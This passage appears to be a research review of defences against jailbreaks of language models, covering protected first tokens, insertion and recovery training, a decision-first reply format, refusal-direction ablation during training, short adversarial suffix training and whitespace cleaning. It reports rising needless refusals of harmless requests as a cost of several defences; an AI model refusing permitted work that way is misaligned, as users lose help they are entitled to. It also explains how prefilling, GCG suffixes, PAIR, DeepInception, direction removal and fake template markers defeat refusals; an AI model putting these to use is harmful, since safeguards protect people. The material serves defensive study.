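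Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the opening of the reply instead of deepening the training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples normally makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, so they penalised changes to its predictions, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. The share of harmful replies after fine-tuning fell from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama-2 and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Gemma. The penalty slightly limited what Llama-2 could learn from harmless data. After training on school arithmetic, its accuracy was 37.4% with the penalty and 41.7% without it, while Gemma's hardly differed.

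Preserving the opening is evidently enough to stop most harmful answers from starting. But the model wrote every reply in this test from its first word, so the fine-tuning may have changed, undetected, how it would continue a harmful answer already begun.

### Harmful text further into the reply

Recovery training protects a model less well when harmful text comes in the middle of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has taken. They therefore trained against harmful text at any position.

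For each request, they cut a written refusal at 32 random points and added the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. They then picked the point with the largest value of

margin = (average log-probability of the harmful continuation) − (average log-probability of the likeliest refusal),

which is where the model most prefers to go on. They trained it to refuse from there. The table compares this insertion training with recovery training on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

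| Position and length of harmful passage | Recovery training | Insertion training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| Inside a refusal, 100 tokens | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| Start of the reply, 25 tokens | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| Start of the reply, 100 tokens | 20.9% | 21.2% |

Models seem to recover best in the situations they were trained on. Insertion training nearly removed the weakness it targeted, and much of the benefit carried over to the start of the reply. But the model still failed on about a fifth of the 100-token openings, compared with only 5.9% of passages of the same length inside a refusal, perhaps because the earlier refusal gave it something to return to. A general rule to stop whenever its text turns harmful would have worked equally well in both positions. On Gemma-2-9B, insertion training was clearly worse than recovery training at the start of the reply,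 with failure rates of 13.8% and 7.1% on 25-token openings.

Insertion training also reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes on Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5%, and that of PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, from 7.5% to 1.0%. The training did not alter the user's message, so these attacks probably depend in part on the model's tendency to continue a harmful reply. But the comparison was with the original model, not one given the same amount of ordinary refusal training.

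The measurements also have problems. In the tests with harmful passages, Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as failed if a refusal phrase appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens, so a reply that apologised and then carried on would have counted as safe. They report no figures for usefulness or needless refusals, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the model refusing too readily.

### Writing the decision down first

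*ShallowDefend* keeps the early decision but makes it explicit. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if the decision fits whether the conversation is known to be harmful or harmless, and a reply follows. If no reply were required, the model could earn the reward on harmful conversations by writing "refuse" and stopping.

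On five sets of multi-message attacks, training raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking the untrained models to write an assessment and a decision raised it only to 66.3% and 71.8%, respectively. Attacks written by people remained the hardest to resist, with 58.5% safe replies from the trained Llama and 75.2% from the trained Qwen. All the attacks followed fixed scripts, so no attacker could adapt to the new format.

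Needless refusals rose sharply. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen. On a second set, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% on Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% on Qwen. Some of the extra safety therefore probably comes from a lower threshold for refusing, although scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

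The researchers overwrote the model's written decision to test whether it controls the reply. Forcing an untrained model to write "refuse" made every reply safe, while forcing it to write "comply" removed most of its safety. The trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones even after a forced "comply", so training had strengthened the reply as well as the decision. The researchers also removed parts of the format. Removing the assessment weakened the method relatively little. Removing the decision line, so that the model assessed the request without committing to a decision, reduced safety on every test and left the model less safe than the original against attacks written by people.

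The researchers then let the model decide to refuse and prefilled the start of a harmful reply after that decision. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama lost its safety gradually, but the trained Qwen did little better than the untrained one once the prefilled text grew longer. The weak point has moved from the first words of the output to the words after the decision. This still helps against an ordinary user, who can't write in either place. It also suggests that deciding early is a problem only if the model decides badly or someone else can write the words that follow.

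### Training without the refusal direction

Removing the refusal direction, the difference between a model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests, stops most refusals in an ordinary model. This may be because a network can only produce refusals this way, or because ordinary training never requires it to develop another. Xie and colleagues tested this by removing the direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions while they trained models to refuse. To reduce the loss, a model had to refuse even when part of its usual signal was missing. Their full method, DeepRefusal, combines this with recovery examples, and they also tested each part separately on Llama-3-8B. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded.

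| Training | Prefilling | Direction removed | GCG suffix | Request disguised as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% | 62.0% | 58.8% |
| With recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| With random removal | 83.7% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| With both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Training on recovery examples stopped prefilling attacks but barely helped against removal of the refusal direction, while training with that direction randomly removed did the reverse. This is some of the best evidence about causes, because it shows that a model can have one weakness without the other. Prefilling must therefore work for some reason other than the model's reliance on that direction.

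Each kind of training alone reduced the success of GCG suffixes from 62% to 50%, but both together reduced it to 2%, far below the 40% or so expected if the two reductions were independent. A likely explanation is that the search for a suffix can exploit either weakness, so fixing one leaves the other available. A general readiness to refuse doesn't explain the result, since of the three versions the researchers checked, the one with only ordinary refusal training refused harmless requests most often (39.5%, against 20.0% with recovery examples and 29.0% with both). However, the suffix tests used only 100 requests, and the researchers tested each kind of training separately on only one model.

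Random removal had to be frequent to work. The researchers chose each layer with probability p, and each position within a chosen layer with the same probability, so they removed the direction at p² of all places on average. Removing the direction afterwards still defeated refusals 73.5% of the time at p = 0.3 (9% of places), but only 3.3% of the time at p = 0.5 (25% of places). Presumably, when removal was rare, the missing signal was still available to the model elsewhere. Needless refusals increased with p, from 20.0% with no removal to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% when the direction was removed everywhere. The quality of Llama-3's conversation also fell, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, although its general knowledge was almost unchanged.

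Training might have spread refusal through the network or only moved it to a new direction. To check this in Llama-3, the researchers recalculated the direction after training and also tried directions found by three other methods. Removing any one of these defeated refusals at most 1.3% of the time. In Llama-2, removing the original direction no longer had any effect, but removing the recalculated one succeeded 36.9% of the time, so refusal had partly moved to a new direction that the same procedure could find. Reliance on one direction therefore depends at least partly on training, though training reduced it more in Llama-3 than in Llama-2.

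After the full training, requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.2% or less on the other three models. A model can apparently refuse without its usual refusal direction and still fail to recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form.

### Suffixes, scenarios and rewritten requests

Another approach is to train models on the attacks themselves. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the suffixes in training need to be. They proved an upper limit on the error that a suffix can cause, which contains a term proportional to

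M_attack² / M_train⁴,

where M_attack is the length of the attacker's suffix and M_train is the length used in training. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the top of the fraction grows 16-fold. Doubling the training length makes the bottom grow 16-fold too, which cancels the change. In other words, the training length only has to keep pace with the square root of the attack length.

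The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chat model. This system has one layer of attention without the softmax step, and it predicts numbers from examples in its input. The attacker adds slightly altered examples at the end of the input. The theorem shows how the two lengths scale together, but not that any particular length is enough to protect Vicuna.

To check this on real models, Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse requests with GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG succeeded more often as the ratio √M_attack / M_train rose, with correlations above 0.7 on every model. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced success by at least 30% at every attack length. The ratio predicted the success of other suffix methods less consistently, in some cases because the training had already reduced their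 success to nearly zero. Since training on short suffixes also protects against long ones, both probably exploit much the same weakness, and long suffixes mainly exploit it more strongly.

The researchers also tried two attacks that don't use suffixes, PAIR and DeepInception, which places the request in a fictional scenario.

| Suffix length in training | DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | PAIR, Vicuna-7B | DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B |
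|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 76% | 84% | 89% | 71% |
| 5 tokens | 39% | 53% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 tokens | 15% | 48% | 0% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 0% | 42% | 0% | 25% |
| 50 tokens | 0% | 55% | 0% | 26% |

The longer the suffixes Vicuna was trained against, the less often DeepInception succeeded, as with the suffix attacks. PAIR's success rate fell at first and then stayed around 50%. If PAIR depended on the same weakness as the suffix attacks, training against longer suffixes should have kept reducing its success rate. Fu and colleagues conclude that suffix attacks and other attacks may work by different mechanisms.

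That seems right for PAIR, but DeepInception also fell to zero, and it doesn't use a suffix. A suffix leaves the harmful request visible and interferes with the refusal, so a model can learn to ignore the suffix. PAIR rewrites the request itself, often until it looks legitimate, so a model that ignores strange endings must still recognise what the new wording asks for. PAIR can also adapt to the retrained model's refusals, which DeepInception's fixed scenario can't do. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. PAIR's initial drop, which was much larger on Qwen, suggests that it shares some of the suffixes' weakness or that the training made both models more cautious in general.

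The training made the models' ordinary answers worse, though judges still preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model about half the time or more.

### Removing stray characters

If one added space can defeat a model, the obvious defence is to delete it. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot-control models, describes the usual procedure. Software turns tabs, line breaks and unusual kinds of space into ordinary spaces, reduces each run of spaces to one, and deletes any at the start or end of the input.

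Stripping trailing whitespace from the user's message would do nothing against the attack on Vicuna, because Lin and colleagues added the space after the end of the template. Stripping it from the complete input would remove the space but could also damage the template. Llama-3's template, for example, ends in line breaks, and deleting them would change the exact position from which the model normally starts its replies. Stripping whitespace would also not remove the punctuation marks that worked almost as well as the space on Vicuna.

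A service can instead build the template itself and accept no text after the final label. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen et al., 2026) recommends limits of this kind. Such limits would stop outside users from adding the space, but not anyone who runs the model on their own machine.

Users can also imitate a template inside their own message, and deleting the real markers from the message does not reliably stop them. *ChatInject* (2025) found that markers with small spelling changes got past this kind of filtering and still worked better than the same attacks without markers. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) included invented role labels in its training examples because attackers can substitute them when a service removes the real ones. Models evidently respond to text that only resembles their markers, so a complete list of forbidden strings is hard to write.

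Cleaning the input and enforcing the template leave the model's weights unchanged, so Vicuna would still fail if the space reached it another way. Lin came closer to repairing the model by fine-tuning Vicuna to expect a space, but other punctuation still defeated its safeguards.

Shen et al. propose training on many templates, with varied markers and cues for the start of the reply, but leave the testing to future work. If Vicuna's refusals depend on one exact starting position, such training should also protect it against characters not included in the training. After recovery training, by contrast, an added space might still lead Vicuna to begin a numbered list, but the model should stop once the list turns harmful. None of the retraining studies tried an added space on its retrained models, so both predictions remain untested.
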